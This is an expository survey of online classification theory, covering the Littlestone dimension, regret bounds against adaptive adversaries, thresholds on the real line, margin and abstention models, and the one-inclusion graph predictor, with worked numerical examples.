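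If L is infinite, H shatters a tree of depth T for every T. The adversary can walk down this tree, presenting a new input in each round, so that the learner makes T/2 mistakes in expectation while some rule in H makes none. Regret that grows more slowly than T is therefore possible exactly when L is finite, which is also the condition for a finite mistake bound when some rule in H fits the labels.

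### Random signs on a tree

The two 2009 bounds differ by a factor of about 2√(ln T), or 7.4 for a million rounds. Ben-David and colleagues believed that L was the right measure but admitted that the logarithm could "hide a surprise". Closing the gap required a different method of bounding regret, which Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2010) had introduced in *Online Learning*.

Their measure is the sequential Rademacher complexity. Picture a binary tree of inputs with depth T, and walk down it by tossing a fair coin in each round. The coin gives a sign εₜ, either +1 or −1, which also decides the branch to take. At the end, pick the rule in H whose 1s coincide best with the plus signs. The complexity is the expected score of that rule on the worst tree:

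R(H) = max over trees of E [ max over h in H of Σ εₜ h(xₜ) ]

R measures how well H can fit random signs when each input may depend on the earlier signs. A class with a single rule has R = 0, since the signs average out. If H shatters a tree of depth T, then for every sequence of signs some rule gives 1 exactly where the sign is plus, so R = T/2.

The best possible regret is at most 2R(H). The proof starts by reversing the order of play, so that in each round the adversary announces the distribution of the input and label before the learner predicts. A minimax theorem shows that this doesn't change the best possible regret. A learner that knows the distribution can do at least as well in expectation as any rule in H, so its regret is at most the largest gap, over all rules, between a rule's expected and actual number of mistakes.

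We can replace the expected mistakes with mistakes on a second, independent draw from the same distribution. The two draws are interchangeable, so swapping them at random with a fair coin does not change the expected value, but it puts a random sign in front of their difference. Bounding the two terms of the difference separately gives the factor of 2. The inputs must be arranged in a tree because the later distributions depend on what has happened so far. In the classical version for independent samples, a list of inputs is enough.

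For a finite list of N predictors that answer 0 or 1, Rakhlin and colleagues show that the expected score of the best predictor is at most √(2T ln N). The list only has to contain, for every rule and every path through the tree, a predictor that agrees with the rule along that path. This can take far fewer predictors than there are rules. In one of their examples, the last level of the tree has 2^(T−1) different inputs, and each rule gives 1 to one of them and 0 to every other input. Two predictors are enough, one that always answers 0 and one that answers 1 only in the last round.

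In general, however, their list is as long as the list of SOA copies, so their regret bound also contained the factor √(ln T). The approach proves only that a good learner exists, because the minimax theorem doesn't construct one.

### How the logarithm disappeared

Alon, Ben-Eliezer, Dagan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* that the best achievable regret is at most a constant times √(LT). Together with the lower bound, this determines the best regret up to a constant factor for every class with finite L.

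The class of singletons shows where the logarithm comes from. SOA predicts 0 until it sees a 1, so a copy of SOA matches the singleton at the point a only if it reverses SOA's prediction the first time a appears. A reversal round picked at random is the right one with probability 1/T. This leads to the ln T because Hedge's regret bound depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates.

Suppose the copy only has to agree with the singleton on all but an ε fraction of the rounds. If a appears in fewer than εT rounds, the copy that never reverses SOA works. If a appears more often, any of its first εT appearances works as the reversal round, because the copy makes fewer than εT errors before the reversal and none after it. A random choice now succeeds with probability at least ε, however long the game is.

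The same idea works for any finite L. A copy now updates its version space only when it reverses SOA, so each correct reversal lowers the dimension by at least 1 and the copy needs at most L of them. A random list of rounds succeeds with probability at least (cε)^L for some constant c. Alon and colleagues call such a random family a fractional cover and prove that its size, 1 divided by the chance of success, is at most (C/ε)^L for a constant C. This bound does not depend on T. A fixed share of the copies must be good for each path, but no short list has to contain a good copy for every path. The bound on the best score also holds with shares in place of counts.

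Using a single value of ε would bring back the logarithm. Disagreement in εT rounds can add εT to the regret, so ε would have to shrink roughly like 1/√T, which makes ln(1/ε) grow like ln T. Chaining avoids this by using many values of ε together.

Each rule can be written as an approximation accurate to within ε = 1/2 plus a series of corrections that refine it to within 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The correction at scale ε is nonzero in only about εT rounds, so a typical signed sum over it has size √(εT) instead of √T. The largest such sum over all possible corrections is then about √(εT · L ln(C/ε)). For ε = 2^(−j), this is roughly proportional to √(LT) · √(j/2^j). The sum of √(j/2^j) over all j is about 4.1, so the total is roughly proportional to √(LT). With a cover whose size grew like T^L, each term and the total would contain a factor of √(ln T).

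The regret bound was an application of a result about sampling. Alon and colleagues study a sampler that keeps a random part of a stream of items, while an adversary chooses each item after seeing what the sampler has kept so far. They ask when the sample still represents the stream, meaning that every set in a given family contains nearly the same share of both. This holds exactly for the online learnable families, those with finite L.

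### When the best rule errs rarely

Regret of order √(LT) is a pessimistic estimate when some rule almost fits the labels. Suppose the best rule makes at most M mistakes. The learner can then set Hedge's η higher, so that weights fall faster after a mistake. The proof changes in one step. In each round the total weight shrinks by a factor of 1 − q(1 − e^(−η)), where q is the learner's chance of a mistake, and this is at most e^(−q(1 − e^(−η))). Comparing the final total with the weight of the best predictor, as before, gives

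expected mistakes ≤ (ηM + ln N)/(1 − e^(−η))

With η = ln(1 + √(2 ln N / M)), the right-hand side is at most M + √(2M ln N) + ln N. Ben-David and colleagues apply this bound to both the rules and the copies of SOA, so ln N can again be the smaller of ln|H| and L ln T.

For eight thresholds, the regret is then at most 8.5 if the best rule makes 10 mistakes and at most 22.5 if it makes 100, however long the game lasts. Over 1,000 rounds, this bound is smaller than the general bound of 32 if the best rule makes at most 218 mistakes.

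In *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension*, Filmus and colleagues find the exact optimum by extending the randomised Littlestone dimension to trees in which every path fits some rule with at most M exceptions. The optimum is again half the largest expected path length. Their learner tracks how many errors each rule has left, starting from M, and discards a rule that errs when it has none left.

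Cover's two rules, "always 0" and "always 1", make a small example. If neither rule may err again, the learner makes one fair guess and expects 0.5 mistakes. If "always 0" may not err again but "always 1" may err once, a label of 1 leaves only "always 1", and the adversary can use its remaining error to force one more mistake. A label of 0 leaves two rules that may not err again, so the learner expects 0.5 more mistakes. The learner balances the two cases by answering 1 with probability ¾, which gives ¼ + 1 = ¾ + 0.5 = 1.25 expected mistakes. If both rules may err once, either label leads to this position, so the optimum is 0.5 + 1.25 = 1.75. With ten errors each, the formula gives about 11.85 expected mistakes, compared with a guarantee of 14.4 from Hedge.

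For a general class, Filmus and colleagues show that the best possible regret is √(ML) + L, up to constant factors. The upper bound builds on the 2021 result. An adversary that can force m expected mistakes can force at least m − 1 of them within O(m) rounds. Setting T = O(m) in the √(LT) bound gives m ≤ M + O(√(mL)), and solving for m gives the result. For the lower bound when M is larger than L, the adversary plays the coin-tossing strategy for M rounds. It then uses up the best rule's remaining errors, forcing the learner to make almost one mistake for each.

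A deterministic learner must make about twice as many mistakes, 2M plus terms of order L and √(ML). The learner also has to know M. To remove this requirement, Filmus and colleagues run one learner for each possible value of M and combine them with Squint, a relative of Hedge. This adds a logarithmic factor inside the square root, and they leave open whether a better method could avoid it.

### Labels flipped at random

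Ben-David and colleagues also analysed a milder model of imperfect data than arbitrary labels. A rule in H determines the true labels, but each label the learner receives is wrong with probability at most γ < ½, independently of the others. The inputs remain unrestricted.

Since true labels exist, it makes sense to count the learner's disagreements with them, its true mistakes.

Hedge with η = ½ ln((1 − γ)/γ) makes at most ln N / (1 − 2√(γ(1 − γ))) true mistakes in expectation. The proof tracks the logarithm of the ratio of the total weight to the true rule's weight. This logarithm starts at ln N and never falls below 0. In each round, the learner's chance of a true mistake is v, the share of weight on predictors that disagree with the true label.

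1. If the learner receives the true label, the predictors that disagree with it lose weight, and the ratio changes by a factor of 1 − (1 − e^(−η))v.
2. If the learner receives a flipped label, the true rule and the predictors that agree with it lose weight, and the ratio changes by a factor of 1 + (e^η − 1)v.
3. Let p be the probability of a flip. Since ln(1 + x) ≤ x, the logarithm falls on average by at least v(1 − pe^η − (1 − p)e^(−η)). For p ≤ γ and the chosen η, this is at least v(1 − 2√(γ(1 − γ))).
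4. The total fall cannot exceed ln N, which bounds the sum of all the v.

For γ = 0.25, the expression 1 − 2√(γ(1 − γ)) is about 0.134, so the bound is about 7.5 ln N. With eight thresholds, the learner therefore disagrees with the true rule at most about 15.5 times in expectation. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the learner receives about 250 false labels in 1,000 rounds and about 250,000 in a million rounds, but the bound is the same in both cases. With eight thresholds, the bound is 5.2 for γ = 0.1 and 103 for γ = 0.4, and it grows without limit as γ approaches ½, where the labels carry no information.

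For an infinite class, the algorithm has to use the copies of SOA, so ln N in the bound becomes L ln T. For singletons on the real line, with γ = 0.25 and a million rounds, the bound is then about 103 true mistakes. Each true mistake adds at most 1 to the regret against the true rule, so that regret is also at most about 103. The 2009 bound for arbitrary labels gives about 2,600.

The logarithm is sometimes unavoidable here. Ben-David and colleagues show that an adversary can force true mistakes of order k ln T for the class of rules that give 1 to exactly k points of an infinite domain, which has L = k. For k = 1, the adversary repeatedly shows n points in the same order, and the learner has to find the one whose true label is 1. With γ = 0.25, each of the other points receives the label 1 in all of the first j passes with probability 1/4^j. Among 1,024 points, some are likely to do so for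 about the first five passes, and until then the learner still has a substantial chance of error in every pass. The number of such passes grows like ln n, and the whole game takes about n ln n rounds, so ln n is of the same order as ln T. Whether a similar lower bound holds for every class was an open question in 2009.

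## Thresholds on the real line

When a threshold can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the adversary can keep halving the set of possible thresholds forever. The VC dimension is still 1, but the Littlestone dimension is infinite, and the adversary can force a mistake in every round.

### The binary-search adversary

As on the points 1 to 7, the adversary presents the midpoint of the remaining cuts and declares each prediction wrong. A label of 1 means the cut is at the input or to its right, and a label of 0 means it is to the left. In this example, the learner predicts 0 in the first round and then repeats the last true label.

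| Round | Cuts still possible | Input | Prediction | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 (mistake) |
| 2 | 1/2 to 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 0 (mistake) |
| 3 | 1/2 to 3/4 | 5/8 | 0 | 1 (mistake) |
| 4 | 5/8 to 3/4 | 11/16 | 1 | 0 (mistake) |
| 5 | 5/8 to 11/16 | 21/32 | 0 | 1 (mistake) |

The cut 21/32 fits all five labels. In binary it is 0.10101, and its digits are the true labels in order. Each midpoint's label is the next binary digit of the cut. Every string of binary digits gives some number, so the adversary can reject every answer and some cut will still fit the labels.

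The VC dimension does not capture this because it is defined on points fixed in advance. Thresholds can label ten fixed points in only 11 ways, but ten rounds of binary search can produce all 1,024 label sequences because each input depends on the labels before it. The mistake tree contains 1,023 different inputs, and each game uses ten of them.

Even a learner that randomizes its predictions makes T/2 mistakes in expectation against an oblivious adversary. Before play starts, the adversary tosses T fair coins and uses the results as the binary digits of the cut. The input in round t consists of the first t − 1 digits followed by a 1, so the tosses 1, 0, 1 give the inputs 1/2, 3/4 and 5/8. By round t the learner has seen only the digits that earlier labels revealed, so it errs with probability 1/2, as in any random walk down a mistake tree. Over a million rounds it makes 500,000 mistakes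 in expectation, while one threshold makes none.

### Ever finer inputs

After t rounds the remaining interval has width 2^(−t). On a line one metre long, the interval is narrower than an atom after 34 rounds. After 20 rounds, a uniformly random input would land in it with probability of about one in a million, but the adversary always chooses an input inside it. Real measurements have limited resolution, so infinite L may look like an artefact of the real numbers.

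Computers usually store real numbers in a 64-bit format called double precision. From 0 to 1, this format has 1,023 ranges of 2⁵² numbers each, plus the number 1, or about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ points. There is one more threshold than points, which makes 1,023 × 2⁵² + 2 thresholds. The base-2 logarithm of this number is just under 62, so the Littlestone dimension L is 61.

The numbers in this format are concentrated near zero, and half of them are smaller than about 10^(−154). The adversary can force all 61 mistakes only if its first input is below 10^(−77). If it starts with 1/2 and the label is 1, only 2⁵² + 1 cuts remain, and it can guarantee only 53 mistakes in total.

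With finite-precision inputs, a single threshold is learnable online. SOA makes at most 61 mistakes on consistent labels, however long the game lasts. With arbitrary labels, the best possible regret over 10,000 rounds is between about 275 and 464. When the inputs are uniformly random, a cover of 1,000 thresholds gives a regret bound of about 191, so letting the adversary choose the inputs increases regret substantially but does not prevent learning.

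The number 61 depends on the storage format, though. The same learning problem has L = 29 in single precision and L = 13 in half precision. A class made of d separate threshold problems has VC dimension d and, in double precision, L = 61d. For a neural network with a million 32-bit parameters, the general bound L ≤ log₂|H| allows up to 32 million mistakes, which is uninformative in a game of 32 million rounds or fewer.

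### Chains of thresholds

Binary search works with any set of rules that behave like thresholds on some list of inputs. A chain of length k consists of inputs x₁, …, xₖ and rules h₁, …, hₖ for which hᵢ(xⱼ) = 1 exactly when i ≤ j. L is infinite exactly when H contains arbitrarily long chains. *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension* (Alon, Livni and colleagues, 2018) derives this from work by the logicians Saharon Shelah and Wilfrid Hodges, and uses it to study learning from sensitive data.

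One direction follows from the count for finite sets of thresholds: a chain of length k gives L ≥ ⌊log₂ k⌋. For the other direction, take a deep mistake tree that H shatters and extract a chain from it:

1. Pick any available rule h and colour every input in the tree by the label that h gives it. A combinatorial lemma guarantees a complete subtree, about half as deep, whose inputs all have the same colour.
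2. Record h and the root x of that subtree, then follow the branch on which x gets the other label. All rules on this branch disagree with h at x, while h gives a single label to x and to all the inputs that remain.
3. Repeat with the remaining tree. Each repetition uses up about half of the depth, so a tree of depth n yields about log₂ n recorded pairs.
4. At least half of the pairs have the same colour. These pairs form a chain, although for one of the two colours the order has to be reversed and the chain is one step shorter.

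A more careful count shows that the longest chain has at least ⌊log₂ L⌋ rules, and it has at most 2^(L+1) − 1 by the first direction.

A chain is still a chain when inputs and rules swap roles. Malliaris and Moran (2021), in *Agnostic Online Learning and Excellent Sets*, point out that a finite L therefore stays finite after the swap. Its value can change considerably. For example, the class of all possible rules on 2^d points has L = 2^d, which drops to d after the swap. Hatami and Lalov (2026), in *Littlestone Dimension and Its Dual*, proved that L is at most exponential in its value after the swap, improving on an earlier doubly exponential bound. ChatGPT produced the proof after Yuval Filmus gave it a draft of the paper that contained a weaker result.

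Many common classes contain chains of every length, so they are not online learnable against a worst-case adversary. Examples include intervals and decision trees that split on a real-valued feature, because a single split is a threshold. Linear classifiers are another example, because they act as thresholds on inputs along a line. Neural networks with real-valued inputs usually contain linear classifiers, so the same result applies to them.

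Some infinite classes have finite L. Bun, Livni and Moran (2021), in *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction*, note that these include classes defined by polynomial equations of bounded degree, while classes defined by inequalities can have infinite L. For example, suppose each rule gives 1 only to the points on one line in the plane. A learner that answers 0 to every new point until two different points have been labelled 1 makes at most two mistakes, because those two points determine the line. If each rule instead gives 1 to the points on or below a line, L is infinite.

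### Learning in the limit

Binary search needs only rational cuts, so even the class of thresholds with rational cuts has infinite L and no mistake bound that holds for every cut. A learner can still get a bound that depends on the true cut. It lists the cuts as 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4 and so on, and predicts with the first one that fits every label so far. Each mistake eliminates at least one cut, so if the true cut is nth on the list, the learner makes at most n − 1 mistakes.

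That is four mistakes for the cut 2/3 and 319 for 21/32, which is in place 320. A weighted majority vote has a much smaller bound, which grows like log n, as in Podnieks's result for infinite lists of functions. If the cut in place n gets weight 1/(n(n + 1)), the weights add up to 1, and the halving argument gives at most log₂(n(n + 1)) mistakes, which is 16 for the cut 21/32. Either way, each cut has a finite bound, but no single bound holds for all cuts, and the adversary has to use a cut further down the list to force more mistakes.

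Every countable class, meaning one whose rules can be put in an infinite list, has this kind of guarantee. Blanchard, Shetty and Rakhlin (2026), in *Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness*, observe that some learner's error rate tends to zero even if the class has infinite VC dimension and the inputs are unrestricted. The speed of convergence may depend on the adversary's choices, so nobody can say in advance after how many rounds the error rate will be below 1%.

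Lu (2023), in *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?*, proved that a learner can keep its errors finite exactly when H is a countable union of classes with finite L. Any infinite set of thresholds has infinite L, so a class of thresholds can meet this condition only if it is a countable union of finite sets, which makes it countable. Learning in the limit is therefore possible for the set of all thresholds with rational cuts but not for the set of all thresholds with real cuts.

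With real cuts, the adversary can force infinitely many mistakes in a single endless game if it shrinks the remaining interval slightly after each round, so that the endpoints stay away from the inputs already used. Without this step, the labels 0, 1, 1, 1, … on the inputs 1/2, 1/4, 3/8, 7/16, … would require a cut below 1/2 but at least as large as every later input. No such cut exists, because those inputs approach 1/2.

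### A margin around the boundary

Binary search works by bringing the inputs ever closer to the cut, which a margin condition rules out. For linear rules that label an input x by the sign of ⟨w, x⟩, where w and x have length at most 1, the condition is that some w gives every input the right sign and satisfies |⟨w, x⟩| ≥ μ for every input, with μ > 0.

The Perceptron, an algorithm from the 1950s, then makes at most 1/μ² mistakes. It starts with the vector v = 0 and predicts the sign of ⟨v, x⟩. After a mistake, it adds x to v if the true sign is positive and subtracts x otherwise.

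1. Each mistake raises ⟨w, v⟩ by at least μ, so after M mistakes ⟨w, v⟩ is at least Mμ.
2. Each mistake raises the squared length of v by at most 1, because the correction never points in the direction of v. After M mistakes, v has length at most √M.
3. Since w has length at most 1, ⟨w, v⟩ cannot exceed the length of v. So Mμ ≤ √M, which gives M ≤ 1/μ².

Ben-David and colleagues define a margin version of L, which requires some rule to fit each path of the tree with margin μ. For these rules, they give its value as 1/μ². A tree that reaches this value uses 1/μ² mutually perpendicular inputs of length 1. For any choice of signs, adding up the inputs with those signs and multiplying the sum by μ gives a vector w that has length 1 and fits every label with margin μ. With μ = 0.1, the dimension is 100, even if the inputs have more than 100 coordinates.

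This bound is poor for thresholds. If all inputs stay at least 0.01 from the cut, writing the threshold as a linear rule in two coordinates gives μ = 0.005 and a bound of 40,000 mistakes. A learner that tracks the interval that could still contain the cut, and predicts the label of the end nearer the input, makes at most six mistakes, because each mistake at least halves the interval, which never becomes narrower than 0.01.

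A guarantee that assumes a margin no longer holds once inputs come too close to the boundary. Ben-David and colleagues also cover that case, by comparing the learner's mistakes with the best rule's margin mistakes, which include every input that the rule labels correctly but with a margin below μ. The learner's mistakes exceed the best rule's margin mistakes by at most √(T ln T/(2μ²)).

### Easier benchmarks

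*Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (Montasser, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy, 2025) extends this idea from linear rules to any class with finite VC dimension. The adversary may still choose every input and label. In the paper's first benchmark, a rule counts as wrong on x if it gives the wrong label to any point within distance γ of x.

For thresholds with γ = 0.01, the learner rounds each input to the nearest of the 50 points 0.01, 0.03, …, 0.99 and runs Hedge on the 51 thresholds that label these points differently. If a threshold labels everything within 0.01 of x correctly, it also labels the rounded point correctly, so one of the 51 makes no more mistakes than the benchmark. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner exceeds the benchmark by at most 140 mistakes in expectation. With γ at one millionth, this bound rises only to 256.

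For a general class, the excess is at most √(T d ln(eN/d)), where N is the smallest number of points such that every possible input is within γ of one of them. For some classes, this bound is optimal up to a constant factor. Montasser and colleagues build such a class from d separate threshold problems on points more than 2γ apart, where the adversary can run a binary search on each problem without choosing a point within γ of a cut.

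Under this guarantee, the learner still errs half the time against the binary-search adversary. From the seventh round on, each input lies within 0.01 of every remaining threshold, so the benchmark counts all of them as wrong in every round. The learner's regret is low only because the benchmark has become worse than guessing.

A second benchmark is less strict. It adds random Gaussian noise to x and counts a rule as right if it labels slightly more than half of the noisy copies correctly. If the noise has standard deviation 0.1 and the required share is 55%, a threshold fails only on inputs that it mislabels or that lie within about 0.013 of its cut. Under the first benchmark with γ = 0.1, it would fail on every input within 0.1 of the cut. The third benchmark is for rules that output a number, which must have the right sign and be larger than γ in size. It requires the outputs to change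 gradually with the input, and a lower bound shows that this condition is necessary.

For linear rules without a constant term, the three benchmarks coincide once the margin γ and the noise level are matched. If inputs have n coordinates and length at most 1, the excess over T rounds is at most √(T n ln(1 + 2/γ)). For a million rounds, ten coordinates and a margin of 0.01, this bound is about 7,300, while the 2009 bound is about 263,000. For the same number of rounds with 1,000 coordinates and a margin of 0.1, the 2009 bound is smaller, at about 26,000 compared with 55,000, because it does not depend on the number of coordinates.

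### Permission to abstain

A learner could also answer "I don't know". *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, by Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, studies games ranging from Littlestone's, where the learner must always predict, to one that allows no mistakes. For thresholds on 1,000 points, a learner can guarantee at most nine mistakes in Littlestone's game, but in the other game the adversary can force it to abstain 1,000 times by presenting the points from right to left and labelling them all 0.

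On the real line, abstaining does not help the learner if every abstention counts against it. Against the coin-tossing binary search, each answer is wrong with probability 1/2, so the learner must abstain in all but 20 rounds to keep its expected mistakes at 10.

In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) therefore let the learner abstain on some inputs without penalty. The learner receives independent draws from one fixed distribution, mixed with any number of inputs inserted by an adversary. One rule in H determines all the labels. Wrong answers always count as errors, but abstentions count only on the random draws, which the learner cannot tell apart from the inserted inputs.

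Suppose H is the class of thresholds and the learner knows that the random draws are uniform between 0 and 1. Over a million rounds, the learner can predict the label of the nearer end of the undecided interval until that interval is narrower than one millionth, then abstain on inputs inside it. Each mistake at least halves the interval, so the learner makes at most 20 mistakes. A random draw lands in the final interval with probability below one millionth, so in expectation the learner abstains on at most one random draw. It also abstains on every later binary-search input, without penalty.

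In *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026) extend this to any class with finite VC dimension d. They measure the remaining uncertainty by summing, for k from 0 to d, β^k times the probability that the version space can label k random draws in every possible way. For thresholds, this is 1 plus β times the probability that a draw lands in the undecided interval. The learner abstains if the measure would stay large after either label, and otherwise predicts the label that would leave the measure larger. Each mistake shrinks the measure by a constant factor. With β = T, the learner makes at most d ln(1 + T)/ln(4/3) mistakes and, in expectation, abstains on at most two random draws. For d = 1 and a million rounds, the bound is 48 mistakes. The original method of Goel and colleagues treated each k separately,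 which made its bound grow like d² instead of d.

A learner that does not know the distribution does much worse. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, proved that, even with d = 1, an adversary can force the total of mistakes and charged abstentions up to the order of √T. Blanchard and colleagues then found the exact trade-off against oblivious adversaries. For any α with 0 ≤ α < 1, a learner can keep mistakes to the order of T^α and charged abstentions to the order of dT^(1−α), and for some classes no learner does better. With d = 1 and a million rounds, α = 1/2 gives about 1,000 of each, and α = 1/4 gives about 32 mistakes and 32,000 charged abstentions, up to constant factors.

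These results all assume that some rule fits the labels. Montasser (2026), in *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention*, allows arbitrary labels and an unknown distribution. His learner runs Hedge on brackets, which are pairs of rules that bound a rule in H from below and above. Each bracket predicts where its two rules agree and abstains where they differ. For thresholds, a bracket can be a pair of thresholds at neighbouring past inputs, and it abstains only between them. Hedge lowers a bracket's weight when it predicts wrongly but not when it abstains, and the learner periodically rebuilds the list of brackets from the inputs seen so far.

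The method works against adaptive adversaries for linear classifiers and for neural networks whose units output 0 or 1. It can keep both the excess mistakes and the abstentions that count against the learner to the order of T^(2/3), which is 10,000 in a million rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the class. The learner may abstain on any number of the adversary's inputs without penalty, so the method is of little use where every input needs a decision.

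## Independent inputs from one distribution

The weakest adversary does not choose the inputs. Each input is drawn independently from one fixed distribution, which the learner need not know. If the labels come from a threshold function, a learner can keep its expected mistakes over T rounds to about ln T, whereas the binary-search adversary forces T/2.

### How quickly the gap closes

After n rounds, the true cut lies between the rightmost input labelled 1 and the leftmost input labelled 0. These two inputs determine the label of every input outside the gap between them, so the learner can make a mistake only on an input inside it.

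The new input and the n old ones are independent draws from the same distribution, so each of the n + 1 is equally likely to have arrived last. The last input landed in the gap only if it is the rightmost 1 or the leftmost 0 of all n + 1. At most two inputs can be either of these, so the chance is at most 2/(n + 1). This chance is also the expected probability mass of the gap.

For uniform inputs between 0 and 1 and a cut at 1/2, the expected mass after n draws is exactly (2 − 2^(−n))/(n + 1), or about 0.2 after 9 draws, 0.02 after 99 and 0.002 after 999.

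Suppose the learner tosses a fair coin for inputs in the gap. It errs with probability 1/2 in the first round and at most 1/(n + 1) in round n + 1, so over T rounds its expected number of mistakes is at most

1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T ≈ ln T + 0.08

For T = 1,000 this is 7.0, compared with 500 against the binary-search adversary. For a million rounds it is only 13.9. Half of the 7.0 mistakes occur in the first 30 rounds, whereas an unrestricted adversary can delay mistakes indefinitely.

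No learner can do much better. Suppose the inputs are uniform and the cut is itself a uniformly random number. After n rounds the cut is equally likely to be anywhere in the gap, whose expected mass is 2/(n + 2). The best prediction for an input in the gap is the label of the nearer end, which is wrong a quarter of the time on average. The expected number of mistakes in round n + 1 is therefore 1/(2(n + 2)), which adds up to 3.2 over 1,000 rounds. Any learner must therefore make at least that many mistakes in expectation for at least one cut. The total grows without limit as T increases, so even against this adversary, thresholds on the real line have no mistake bound independent of T.

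### The one-inclusion graph

Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth (1988), in *Predicting 0, 1-Functions on Randomly Drawn Points*, gave a predictor that extends this counting argument to every class with finite VC dimension d. After n random inputs with labels from some rule in H, it errs on the next input with probability at most d/(n + 1). It works as follows:

1. Take the n labelled inputs together with the new one, and list every way in which H can label these n + 1 points.
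2. Join two labellings by an edge if they differ at exactly one point. The result is the one-inclusion graph.
3. Give every edge a direction, without regard to which of the points is the new one.
4. At most two labellings on the list agree with the n known labels. If there is only one, predict what it gives the new input. If there are two, they differ only at the new input, so an edge joins them. Predict the label from the one that the edge points to.

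Three inputs a < b < c have four threshold labellings: 000, 100, 110 and 111. The graph is a path, and we can point each edge towards the labelling with fewer 1s. If the true labelling is 110, the prediction depends on which input comes last.

| Last input | Known labels | Labellings that fit | Prediction | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | b = 1, c = 0 | 110 | 1 | 1 |
| b | a = 1, c = 0 | 100 and 110 | 0 | 1 (mistake) |
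| c | a = 1, b = 1 | 110 and 111 | 0 | 0 |

The predictor makes a mistake only on b, because the edge for b points away from the true labelling. In general, the number of inputs that would cause a mistake if they came last equals the number of edges pointing away from the true labelling. Each input is equally likely to come last, so if at most d edges point away from each labelling, the chance of a mistake is at most d/(n + 1). For thresholds this is 1/(n + 1), the same as for the coin-tossing learner from the second round on.

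We still need to direct the edges so that at most d leave each labelling. *When are epsilon-nets small?* (2017) sketches why this is possible, using the fact that any part of the graph has at most d times as many edges as labellings. Hall's marriage theorem, a standard result about matchings, then lets us assign each edge to one of its two ends so that no labelling is assigned more than d edges. We point each edge away from the end it is assigned to.

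The bound d/(n + 1) exceeds 1 in the first few rounds, so we count d mistakes for the first d rounds and add d/(n + 1) for each later round. The total over T rounds is at most d + d ln(T/d), which is about 56 mistakes when d = 10 and T = 1,000.

A simpler method is ERM, which here picks any rule in H that fits all the labels so far. For thresholds, its chance of a mistake is at most 2/(n + 1). For other classes, it can exceed the one-inclusion bound by a logarithmic factor. One example is the class of rules that give 1 to at most one point, which has d = 1, on 100 equally likely points whose true labels are all 0. After 400 draws, an average of 1.8 points have not appeared, and ERM can pick a rule that gives 1 to one of them. That rule errs on 1% of inputs, about four times the one-inclusion bound of 1/401.

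*The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is Near-Optimal for the Prediction Model of Learning* (2001) proves that the bound d/(n + 1) is optimal up to a factor that tends to 1. The bound applies to the error averaged over samples, and the error on a single sample can be much larger. Manfred Warmuth conjectured that the one-inclusion graph algorithm also achieves the best possible high-probability guarantee, but *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* (Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2022) refutes this.

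Their main example again uses rules that give 1 to at most one point, now on 2n equally likely points whose true labels are all 0. They direct the edges so that, for at least a 1/(2n + 1) fraction of the samples of n different points, the predictor answers 1 on every point outside the sample and so errs on half of all inputs. The bad samples come from error-correcting codes, so they differ enough from one another that no two require conflicting edge directions. The average error remains of order 1/n, so the bound on expected mistakes over T rounds still holds, but someone who trains on a single sample has a small chance of getting a useless predictor.

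### Noisy labels

If each input and its label are drawn at random together, there may be no rule that fits all the labels. ERM's excess error is of order √(d/n) after n samples, and summing it over T rounds gives regret of order √(dT). Blanchard and colleagues state this rate for a single fixed distribution.

The coin-tossing argument used for mistake trees gives a matching lower bound when the inputs are drawn uniformly from d points that H can label in every possible way.

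If H has infinite VC dimension, learning is impossible even against this adversary. For any T, H can label some set of T² points in every possible way. Suppose the inputs are T uniform draws from that set and the labels are fair coin tosses. The inputs are nearly all different, so some rule in H fits nearly all of the labels, while the learner gets half of them wrong on average, even if it knows the distribution.

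### From online to batch and back

In batch learning, the learner receives all its random samples at once and produces one predictor for future inputs. Rakhlin and colleagues proved in 2011 that, when input-label pairs are drawn independently from an unknown distribution, a class is learnable online exactly when it is learnable in the batch setting. Their proof converts each kind of learner into the other.

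An online learner can use a batch learner by retraining it on all past data before each prediction. Its expected excess error in round t is then the batch learner's after t − 1 samples. This tends to zero as t grows, so the average over T rounds also tends to zero as T grows. The best rule in hindsight can make fewer errors on the observed data than the best rule for the distribution, but for a learnable class the difference per round also tends to zero.

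In the opposite direction, the learner runs the online method on the sample, stops at a random round and keeps its current predictor. Each input is a fresh draw, so this predictor's expected error rate is the average expected error rate over all rounds. If regret grows more slowly than T, the excess error therefore tends to zero. For thresholds, the coin-tossing learner makes at most 7.0 expected mistakes in 1,000 rounds, so the predictor from a random round has an expected error of at most 0.7%. The predictor from the last round is better, at about 0.1%, but in general a regret bound limits only the total over all rounds and doesn't guarantee a low error in any particular round.

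An online learner with mistake bound M also yields a batch learner whose guarantee can hold with high probability. Littlestone noted in 1988 that Angluin's results on queries make this possible. The online learner receives random samples and changes its rule only after a mistake, so it uses at most M + 1 rules. The batch learner outputs the first rule that classifies k samples in a row correctly. A rule with an error rate above ε does this with probability at most (1 − ε)^k, so the probability of outputting such a rule is at most (M + 1)(1 − ε)^k.

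For eight thresholds, M = 3. To get an error rate of at most 1% with probability at least 95%, k = 439 is enough, so the learner needs at most 4 × 439 = 1,756 samples. *From On-Line to Batch Learning* (Littlestone, 1989) improved on this approach by collecting every rule the online learner uses and choosing the one that does best on separate test samples. With SOA as the online learner, this needs on the order of (L + ln(1/δ))/ε samples for an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

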